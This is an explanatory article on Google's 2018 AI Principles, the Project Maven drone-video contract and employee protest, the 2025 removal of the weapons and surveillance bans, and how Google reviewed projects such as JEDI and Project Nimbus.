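# Google's 2018 AI Principles, Project Maven and the 2025 removal of the weapons pledge

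## Project Maven and the employee protest of 2018

Google's AI Principles state how the company will develop and use artificial intelligence. Google published them on 7 June 2018, with seven objectives and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the text and dropped the list. The 2018 version came out of a dispute inside the company over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the Trump administration) programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone video. Google had joined the programme as a subcontractor in 2017 without telling most of its staff. Thousands of employees protested when they found out, and within three months of the first press report the company announced that it would let the contract lapse.

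### What the Pentagon set out to do

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven in a memo of 26 April 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave the team a fairly narrow first task, which was to field software that would help analysts process video from small and medium-altitude drones, or do part of the processing for them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). The team would label data, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect objects, classify them and alert an analyst. Work already planned to bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence if this succeeded.

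The military had a backlog of drone footage. Allen (2017), a researcher who had studied the military's use of AI, wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Much of their work consisted of counting cars and people and typing the counts into a spreadsheet. Nobody ever looked at most of the footage. Yet it could be very valuable. After a roadside bombing in Iraq, for example, analysts could rewind the video to see who had planted the bomb and where they had come from.

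To train software like Maven's, people first mark and name the objects in a large set of images. A neural network, a program with many adjustable internal values, then trains on those images until its output matches the labels. It can then propose labels for new footage. The training set had to be large because a truck looks different from above depending on altitude, camera angle, resolution and crowding. By December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images for Maven by hand, according to Allen, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January.

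Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who led the team, said in 2017 that its immediate focus was 38 classes of object. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. An analyst still reviewed what the software had flagged. In early December 2017, just over six months after the project began, analysts supporting drone missions against ISIS started using the first algorithms. Allen put the programme's cost at about $70 million.

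### What Google supplied and what it expected to earn

Google won its part of the work in September 2017, on an 18-month contract with ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor that acted as an intermediary between Google and the Pentagon. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, told colleagues in an email that the terms ruled out press releases without mutual consent. The Intercept published the email in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

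When the contract became public, Google described its contribution in modest terms. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* quotes a spokesperson who called the work a pilot in which Google gave the Pentagon "open source TensorFlow APIs" to help it recognise objects in unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's software library for building machine-learning systems, which anyone may download, and an API lets other programs use it.

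That account was incomplete at best, because Google was also adapting the open-source library for the military. In October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that divides such work among online workers. The Intercept (2019) reported that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. Leaked documents described the goal as a system in which an official could "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles, in close to real time. Also in October 2017, a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base, a major hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would test the product from June 2018. An internal timeline shows Google engineers working with the military on the user interface and considering "more challenging use-cases". The digital-rights group EFF suspected in 2018 that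 Google was also lending its engineers and expertise, and the timeline supports this.

Reported figures for the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google's cloud business, told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. In a September 2017 email, Black put the total deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Google declined to comment on the emails, which leaves the gap between $9 million and $15 million unexplained.

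Black also wrote that, as the programme grew, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be the revenue Google expected, while The Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) gives it as the expected size of the whole project. The second reading fits Black's words better, and also the later budget, since all of Project Maven received $221 million in fiscal 2020. On that reading, Google would have received part of the $250 million.

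Google stood to gain more from JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure) than from Maven. JEDI was a cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years, which the Pentagon was about to award. Black described Maven as "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud and called the fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless".

### Whether finding objects is part of an attack

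Google defended the work as being for "non-offensive uses only". The software flagged images for a person to review. In an April 2018 statement, published by Gizmodo (2018), the company said the technology was meant to save lives and spare people "highly tedious work". Greene assured employees that the technology would not operate or fly drones or launch weapons.

The Pentagon gave much the same account. Cukor had said in a 2017 talk that AI would not be selecting a target in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. Captain Sean Heritage, of the Pentagon unit that dealt with technology companies, went further and argued that Maven would reduce harm to bystanders. "There's goodness in that," he said, as quoted in C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, still insisted in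 2019 that it had not been "a weapons project". He blamed the dispute on a lack of openness about what the two sides were doing, as reported in FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. Cukor had been less careful in his 2017 talk, where he also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

In their letter, printed in full in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*, the employees who objected accepted that Greene's assurances ruled out "a narrow set of direct applications". But they argued that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to assist in those tasks. For example, a drone films a road, the software picks out a vehicle, an analyst follows it, and a commander may then decide to strike. The employees were concerned about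 this whole sequence, not just the last step, which Google's assurances addressed.

The staff were right that analysing drone footage is connected to attacking people. The Bend Bulletin noted that some drones relied on this kind of image analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Allen, who admired the programme, wrote that drone surveillance can also help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and so may lawfully be attacked.

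Heritage had a real argument that better image analysis need not make a war worse, because an analyst who sees more clearly may spare people whom a less informed one would have endangered. Academics who supported the staff replied in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. They pointed to "signature strikes", in which the US attacked people based on probabilities drawn from long-range surveillance, without evidence of known activities. A more accurate algorithm does not fix that, since the fault lies in the rule for choosing whom to kill. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would reduce or eliminate human review, though this did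 not describe Maven in 2018.

The protesters also faced the practical difficulty that Google's leaving would not take the technology away. C4ISRNET pointed out that the same software could warn a patrol of an ambush or help plan a raid on a camp, and that the Pentagon could keep developing it without Google because the company had built on an open library. But the letter's case did not depend on depriving the Pentagon of the technology. Much of the letter is about users' trust in Google, the company's ability to recruit, and a refusal to "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

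### The protest, February to June 2018

Several senior engineers had raised concerns internally before most of the company knew about Maven. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that an employee then wrote an unsanctioned post about it on Google's internal social network, and that word was spreading by late February 2018. Conger and Cameron broke the story publicly in March. At one of Google's weekly all-hands meetings that month, a woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could tell management that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI. The protest's organisers made sure somebody asked about Maven every week.

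On 4 April, the New York Times published the employees' letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. It opens with the sentence "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". The employees demanded that Google cancel the project immediately and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

Some 3,000 employees had signed by the time of publication, and nearly 4,000 by the middle of May. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) put the count at more than 4,000 on 1 June, and Kowitt gives the eventual total as nearly 5,000. The signatories were a small minority, since Google and its parent company Alphabet had more than 100,000 employees by 2019. Google also described its activist employees in general as a small minority.

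About a dozen people resigned. Gizmodo, which reported the departures in May, called them the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of them thought people, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, while others objected to any military contract or felt executives had stopped listening. Google had promised an ethics policy in March, and staff were still waiting for it. One of them said the company should have dealt with the ethical questions before signing the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven, also quit. She told Kowitt that Google was "building several steps toward killer drones flying around".

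The protest also drew support from outside Google. In April the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking Google to abandon Maven and asking other companies, including Amazon and IBM, to refuse Pentagon work. The academics' letter followed in May. It called on Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and back a ban on autonomous weapons. More than 90 researchers had signed on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Nearly 300 had signed by 15 May, according to The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018). The total passed 700 by 1 June and reached 1,179 by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google's co-founder Larry Page at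 Stanford.

The Intercept published the sales emails on 31 May. The next morning Greene told the cloud division that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Pichai published the AI Principles six days later.

Google met neither demand in full. It let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and the new principles excluded weapons but not military customers. The Intercept (2018) reported on the day of Greene's announcement that the company had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts.

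Google's executives have also played down the role of the protest. "We don't run the company by referendum," Pichai said later that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who build AI. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said in 2019 that the company had pressed "the reset button" on one discrete contract until it had principles and a review process. But Google had defended Maven well into May, and its sales staff had been planning for growth, so it seems unlikely that the company would have stopped without the pressure. Commercial caution may also have contributed, since some officials feared that Google would lose other defence business because of the protests. Similar pressure failed in 2026, when close to 600 employees signed a letter against a classified Pentagon deal and the leadership did not give way, according to Fortune (2026).

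### After the announcement

Google kept working on Maven's image-recognition system until the contract ended. Shortly before then, Walker told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. The new contractor would use Google's ordinary cloud servers "to support some workloads", but not Google's cloud AI services, and Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Walker did not say which workloads these were or what Google would earn from them.

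Outsiders have little way to check how Google's models performed or how the military used them. The Intercept (2019) reported that the Pentagon found 5,000 pages on Google's role in Maven in response to a Freedom of Information Act request and withheld all of them. The information it withheld included the software's false alarm rate. Officials argued that even scattered facts about the programme could help an adversary and endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page needed to be withheld.

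Maven kept growing. Its main software, supplied by the data company Palantir, now combines drone video with satellite images, radar and other intelligence, marks potential targets, and can send a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. The Pentagon says Maven supported targeting for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used it to suggest, locate and rank targets in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

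## What the 2018 principles ruled out and what the 2025 version says

When Sundar Pichai published the AI Principles, Google still had nine months of Maven work left. Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" and expected them to affect its business decisions. In the same post it promised a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so it had reserved the right to revise them. It set out no procedure for revising the principles and no consequence for breaching them.

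Most of the post lists seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy principles, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles.

Under the seventh objective, Google would judge a technology's likely uses by four factors. The first was its primary purpose and likely use, including "how closely the solution is related to or adaptable to a harmful use". The second was whether the technology was unique or generally available, and the third was whether its use would have a significant impact. The fourth was Google's own role, which might be to supply general-purpose tools, integrate tools for a customer, or develop a custom solution. Custom work for a dangerous use would presumably face more scrutiny than a tool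 on sale to everyone, but Google did not explain how it would weigh the factors.

### The four bans and their qualifiers

Besides setting objectives, Google pledged not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas. That wording does not cover every case, because a customer who rents a general tool from Google and puts it to a new use is arguably the one deploying it.

The first area was "technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Because of the word "overall", a technology could hurt some people and still pass if it helped others more. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", with appropriate safety constraints. Google made that judgement itself and did not specify whose benefits and risks counted. This item was hardly a ban, since it mostly restated the first objective, under which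 the likely benefits had to "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks.

The weapons ban covered "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. The word "principal" exempted tools used mostly for something else, such as a translation program that soldiers sometimes used to plan an attack. Under "implementation", the ban also covered a tool designed for harmless work once its main use was hurting people. "Directly" excluded help several steps removed from the injury, though Google did not specify how many. The grammar leaves unclear whether the condition about injuring people applies to weapons or only to "other technologies". If it applies to both, software for shooting down missiles was allowed. If it applies only to other technologies, Google had ruled out every weapon, whatever its target.

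On surveillance, Google ruled out only technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and it did not name the norms. Governments routinely spy on one another and disagree about the limits, so a company could defend a good deal of intelligence work as consistent with what states accept in practice. This ban was in one respect wider than the one on weapons, since it had no "principal purpose" test and the word "use" covers analyzing footage that someone else collected.

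The last ban applied to technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Because it depended on purpose, it might not cover a system built for a lawful end, even if abuses followed. The phrase "widely accepted" also excluded disputed rules. In 2018, for example, campaigners were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, but states had not agreed to one.

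Of the 2018 principles, only the weapons ban plainly ruled out a project such as an accurate missile. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters, so the missile need not violate the ban on unlawful purposes, and a company might sincerely believe that its benefits outweigh its risks. The surveillance ban similarly ruled out spying that a country's own law permits but international norms do not.

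Directly below the list, Google wrote that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue working with governments and the military "in many other areas". It named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and promised to look actively for more such work. These examples did not include intelligence analysis, which Google was then doing for Maven, but they were not exhaustive. The employees who protested against Maven had asked for a much broader policy of never building "warfare technology".

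### Would the weapons clause have banned Maven?

Software that finds objects in drone video is a good test of the clause, since a dispute over such software produced it.

The argument that the clause banned Maven starts from what the military does with the video. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP report in Fortune, describes Maven as research into using AI to "improve the ability of weapons systems to identify targets". By that description, the software helps with the step just before an attack, which looks like directly facilitating injury. The word "implementation" also supports this reading because, whatever Google's engineers intended, the first users were analysts supporting drone missions against ISIS. The protesting employees and the academics who backed them made the underlying argument in April and May 2018, before the clause existed.

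The phrase "principal purpose" is the main obstacle to this reading. Maven's first algorithms mainly spared analysts tedious counting, and the same software had protective uses. People still had to review its output and decide on any strike, so its contribution to an injury was arguably indirect. Google's conduct also fits the view that the clause permitted the work, since otherwise the company would have been breaking its own rule from June 2018 to March 2019. But that is weak evidence, because a company may finish a contract even if it would no longer sign a similar one.

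The clause probably did not ban Maven as it stood in 2018. AFP's description fits the programme's ambitions better than its first product. The four factors gave stronger grounds for refusing the work, since the software was easy to adapt to a harmful use and Google was tailoring it to the customer. But the factors only guided Google's judgement and did not oblige it to refuse anything. Staff who took the new principles as a promise of "no more Mavens" were relying more on how Google would apply them than on their wording.

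The answer would be different for Maven's current targeting software, which is much harder to describe as indirect help.

### The text of 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced both the objectives and the bans. It left the 2018 post online under a short note that it had "made updates", without explaining what they were. The new version, *Our AI Principles*, has three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". The eleven points under these tenets do not include any application that Google will refuse. The words "weapon", "military" and "surveillance" do not appear in the new version.

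| Subject | 2018 principles | 2025 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Likely benefits must "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | Ban on those whose principal purpose or use is injuring people | Nothing |
| Surveillance | Ban where it violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing |
| International law and human rights | Ban on technologies with a purpose contrary to widely accepted principles | An aim of human oversight |
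| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Privacy | Opportunity for notice and consent, control over the use of data | "Promoting privacy and security" |
| Custom or general-purpose work | One of four factors in judging likely uses | Nothing, though the accompanying blog post mentions it |

The 2025 principles keep the test of benefits against risks almost unchanged, now under "bold innovation". Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) calls this test "core" to the principles. The 2025 principles also keep fairness, safety testing and scientific method in some form, and add respect for intellectual property.

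The commitment to international law and human rights weakened more. The 2025 version mentions them only in a point about human oversight, due diligence and feedback. Google wants these checks to fit its users' goals and "social responsibility" as well as widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A military user's goals may conflict with some people's idea of social responsibility, and Google did not say which should take priority.

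The accompanying blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*, is firmer. In it, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote that Google would focus on work that stays "consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". They also kept a version of the 2018 factors, writing that Google would consider whether a job needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on "general purpose, widely-available technology". They did not explain how the answer would affect its decision. These commitments would carry more weight on the principles page, which Google presents as the guide to how it develops and deploys AI.

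Google does not appear to have rewritten the principles again as of early December 2026. Google's *AI Principles*, a PDF from May 2025, has the same eleven points as the web page of 2 December 2025, though the introductions differ slightly. On 8 October 2026 ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the same opening words for the first tenet.

### Google's reasons

Manyika and Hassabis did not mention in their post that Google was dropping the bans, and explained only the update as a whole. They wrote that AI had gone from a niche research topic to something "as pervasive as mobile phones", which countless organisations now built on. The G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had meanwhile published frameworks that gave companies a common baseline. Manyika and Hassabis also described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued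 that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

The common frameworks are a poor reason for dropping the weapons clause, since Manyika and Hassabis did not claim that any of them covered weapons. The argument about democracies is more relevant. Hassabis developed it ten days later in an Axios interview, *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". He also pointed out that many Western and Chinese companies now offered capable models, some open source. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them.

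Google prevents less by refusing to sell a model if anyone can download a good one. This argument is reasonable for general-purpose technology but much weaker for custom work, where Google's engineers may add something a customer could not get elsewhere. Hassabis himself distinguished the two, and his examples of custom work were defence against cyber and biological attacks. The 2018 principles had never ruled those out, and they expressly allowed work on cybersecurity. His examples show why Google might want to work more closely with governments, but not why it had to drop the weapons ban to do so.

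The timing suggests a political motive as well. As AFP noted, the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and Trump had quickly rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Google described the update as long planned, according to a summary of WIRED's *Google Lifts a Ban on Using Its AI for Weapons and Surveillance*. Both could be true, since Google could have planned the change long before and then chosen a convenient moment to publish it.

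Managers were more direct with staff at a Google DeepMind town hall in January 2026. They said the company was "leaning more" into national security work, and Hassabis told employees he was comfortable with the approach, according to TechSpot, which drew on reporting by Business Insider.

### Objections and support in February 2025

Human rights and privacy groups objected within two days. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi said Google had set a "dangerous precedent" after years of recognising that its AI should not contribute to human rights violations. He was concerned about mass surveillance and discrimination as well as weapons. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, made a narrower complaint in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), objecting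 that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language that left room for military weapons and surveillance. Human Rights Watch also condemned the reversal, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the removal erased the work of many people at Google, and that the company "will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). The new wording allows such work but does not commit Google to it, so she was predicting what the company would choose to do.

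Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February, complaining that the blog post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They asked for answers by 7 March on whether Google was developing anything that could count as a weapon, how it would uphold its new commitment to human oversight, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before doing anything that conflicted with the 2018 text. The senators were right that Google had not announced the removal. But they were a little unfair to treat the post's promise to "pursue AI responsibly" as the nearest it came to the subject, because they overlooked its paragraph on international law and bespoke work.

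Outside Google, the AI education company DeepLearning.AI also defended the change, arguing in *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* that democracies have a right to defend themselves and should lead in AI. It noted that the 2018 pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. A supporter could add that an army without the best AI may lose to one that has it, and that Google makes some of the best. This is a serious argument against a blanket ban on weapons work, but a much weaker one for dropping the surveillance ban, which applied only to surveillance that broke international norms.

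### Whether the principles changed

Hassabis has denied that anything fundamental changed. In April 2025, a TIME journalist told him that Google had promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes when it bought the company in 2014, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said no (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). He acknowledged that "we've updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous, but added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that the commitment to respect international law and human rights was "all still in there".

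He was right about the benefits test, which appears in both versions in nearly the same words. He was half right about international law and human rights, which are still in the text but are no longer grounds for refusing a project.

However, the 2018 principles contained both the benefits test and the bans, so Google had to turn down a weapon built to injure people even if it was convinced that the weapon would do more good than harm. Since February 2025, it may accept such a weapon on that ground. Hassabis's statement is therefore false as a description of the two texts.

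Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon, argued in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis had contradicted himself. Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the new principles and then told people that nothing about them had changed.

A more charitable interpretation is that Hassabis meant the values behind the text. He had told Axios in February that "our values and our intent has not changed", which nobody can check by comparing documents. He also argues against fixed rules in general, in a passage Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. Speaking of an earlier attempt to agree a safety charter with Google, Hassabis said it was "not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance", because the lines would probably end up in the wrong places. The weapons clause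 gives him some support, since it probably allowed Project Maven, the project that had prompted it. But that flaw was a reason to rewrite the clause, not to remove it as Google did. Turner made a similar argument about national security, writing that even someone who believes democracies must adopt military AI to survive can want Google to supply some uses and refuse others.

Turner's deeper objection was that weighing benefits against harms is "not a principle". He sees a principle as a commitment people make beforehand so they can't talk themselves out of it later, and nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it". This goes slightly too far, because Google would violate the benefits test if it took on work that it believed did more harm than good. But outsiders rarely know what a company believes. In 2019, if they had learned that Google was designing a guidance system for missiles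 meant to kill people, they could have pointed to the clause that forbade it. Today they would have to show that Google had misjudged the benefits.

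## How Google reviewed projects against the principles

In December 2018, six months after publishing the AI Principles, Google described a formal process for checking new projects, products and deals against them. The wording of the principles left much to judgement, so the staff and executives who ran the reviews largely decided what the four bans meant in practice.

### From request to decision

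Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) says that any employee could ask for a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. Reviewers also checked planned research and customer deals for risky projects that nobody had referred. A central Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment. It started with about half a dozen full-time employees and drew on ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time.

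The team worked out which principles a project touched, estimated its benefits and harms, and looked for similar past cases. It consulted specialists elsewhere in Google on subjects such as privacy and security. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a more formal method the team adopted that year, which defined risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of software that helps doctors diagnose disease, where delay may hurt patients. For a military product, reviewers would have to consider the argument that soldiers may die without it.

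Reviewers usually proposed safeguards before they considered rejecting a project, and the project team adjusted its plans. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* explains that the reviewers could then approve the project, approve it with conditions, or reject it. In most cases they approved a launch if the team followed their suggestions.

Difficult cases and those affecting several products went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. The council could change or stop a project, and its decisions could become company policy. In 2021, for instance, it let research on large language models continue but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full review, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). LaMDA, an early conversational model, had gone through eleven reviews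 by the end of 2022. The council's members had the authority to enforce their final decisions, but some also ran businesses that stood to gain from approval.

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to companies and governments, had two committees of its own. One reviewed the AI products Cloud was building, and the other reviewed proposals for custom AI early in a deal. The deals committee had four senior executives, who all had to agree. It handled only custom work "beyond our generally available products", so a government's request for Cloud's ordinary services would not necessarily have come before it.

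### What the reviewers turned down

The best-documented refusal concerns face recognition. In 2018 Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed that the company not sell a general-purpose face recognition API, and the executive council agreed. Google said it would hold off until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". By 2020 Google was describing itself as the first major company to make that decision.

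Google built a much narrower tool, Celebrity Recognition, which media companies could use to search their film and video archives. It hired BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses on human rights, to assess the tool before release. BSR warned that customers might use it for surveillance. In response, Google restricted access to vetted customers, adopted a narrow definition of "celebrity" and let celebrities opt out. Customers could not add other faces, even for private use.

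In September 2020 a financial company approached Google Cloud about using AI to judge people's creditworthiness. Cloud thought such work could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. But that October an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project, according to Claims Journal (2021). Google explained that a credit product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by race or gender, contrary to its principle on unfair bias. After turning down many similar proposals, Cloud paused all custom work on creditworthiness.

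Cloud also declined to build a system that would use support-line callers' breathing and tone of voice to estimate their stress. Andrew Moore, who led Cloud's AI work, told Fortune (2022) that the danger of racial or ethnic bias was too great. Reviewers sometimes allowed only part of a research project. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes one case in which they let a group publish a paper on speech synthesis but decided against releasing the code or models, because people could use them to imitate someone's voice.

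The reviewers did overrule commercial interests. But none of the detailed cases in Google's annual accounts of the process involved a military customer, and most concerned bias or general misuse, so they are poor evidence of how Google applied the weapons ban.

Google published some detail on the surveillance ban. In 2022 the central team tested a framework under which reviewers looked first at the end use, then at the user, and then at possible safeguards, such as compulsory blurring of faces. Google concluded that acceptable surveillance had to be legitimate, lawful, necessary and proportionate, which somewhat clarified the ban's vague phrase "internationally accepted norms". But the published example was an easy case, a dataset called Dynamic World that uses satellite images to map forests, crops and other land cover.

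### JEDI and the Pentagon's next cloud contract

Google's most prominent refusal of military business came in October 2018, when it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit the AI Principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have.

The first reason was plausible, since the Pentagon wanted a single company to supply computing for a wide range of military work. But the second alone might have caused Google's bid to fail. JEDI is therefore weak evidence that Google gave up $10 billion for its principles. Google also said it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had divided it among several suppliers.

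The Pentagon cancelled the JEDI cloud contract in 2021, and in December 2022 it chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion in total. Google's weapons ban was still in force, but the company could argue that the contract complied because storage and computing power are not weapons, and because the four companies would compete for individual orders and could decline any they did not want.

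Google could assess the purpose of its cloud services before selling them, but it was much less able to find out whether the military then used them mainly to injure people, which the ban also covered. The contract included classified work, and a supplier usually cannot see what a customer does on a classified network.

### Project Nimbus

The same problem was more acute with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Israel's finance ministry announced the award in April 2021 and said the service would cover the "defense establishment" as well as civilian agencies.

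The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers were worried at least four months before the signing that the company's services could be "used for, or linked to, the facilitation of human rights violations". They mentioned Israeli activity in the West Bank.

Google nevertheless accepted terms that limited its power to respond. The contract bars the two companies from denying service to particular government bodies, including the military, or ending it because of a boycott. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that they had also agreed to secretly alert Israel if another country's authorities obtained Israeli data.

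Google says Nimbus is for work in areas such as finance, healthcare, transport and education, not for highly sensitive or classified work. It also says its terms of service prohibit customers from violating people's legal rights or engaging in violence. The Intercept reported in December 2024 that internal documents from Google and the Israeli government contradicted this account. In 2022, The Intercept had reported that the AI tools offered included face detection, object tracking and software meant to infer people's emotions. Face detection finds a face without identifying the person, so selling it did not break Google's policy on face recognition.

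Employees who opposed Nimbus argued that it would help Israel watch Palestinians and expand settlements in the West Bank. In April 2024 dozens of them held sit-ins at Google offices, and Google fired about 50 people, according to the organisers.

These documents show that Google foresaw possible abuses and signed anyway, though they do not establish that Israel used a particular Google service to commit one. Google's defence is still weak, because its terms of service offer little protection if the contract prevents it from cutting off an agency that breaks them. Google has not published any AI Principles review of Nimbus. Cloud's deals committee dealt with custom AI, so it may not have reviewed a contract for standard services.

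Google's approach to Nimbus is hard to reconcile with its decision on face recognition. The reviewers held back a general-purpose face recognition tool and approved a narrow one whose customers Google could vet. With Nimbus, Google sold general-purpose tools to a whole government and gave up much of its freedom to choose who could use them.

### Who checked the reviewers

Google had promised in December 2018 to add a group of outside experts. In spring 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was meant to give impartial guidance, according to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. The council was to have eight members, meet four times that year and consider subjects including military uses of AI. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that Google dissolved it after little more than a week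 amid controversy over several members.

A spokesperson said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. The council would have been a limited check anyway, since eight advisers meeting four times a year could not have examined hundreds of projects. Google later consulted outside experts such as BSR on particular cases, but Google chose the cases and the experts.

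Google kept a library of past decisions for its reviewers. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page Google summary, compares their use of precedent to case law. Courts normally publish their judgments, but Google released only selected examples, so an employee or outside critic could not check whether it had treated a defence ministry as strictly as a bank.

Google's published totals are also hard to interpret. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. It reported "hundreds" of projects in each of its 2019 and 2020 updates and "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews in 2023, more than double the previous year's number, so the 2022 figure was probably below 300. Yet in 2022 Google also wrote of "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which would require an average of more than 500 a year. Either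 the earlier years were much busier or the larger figure includes reviews by other teams. Google did not publish a breakdown of approvals and refusals with these totals.

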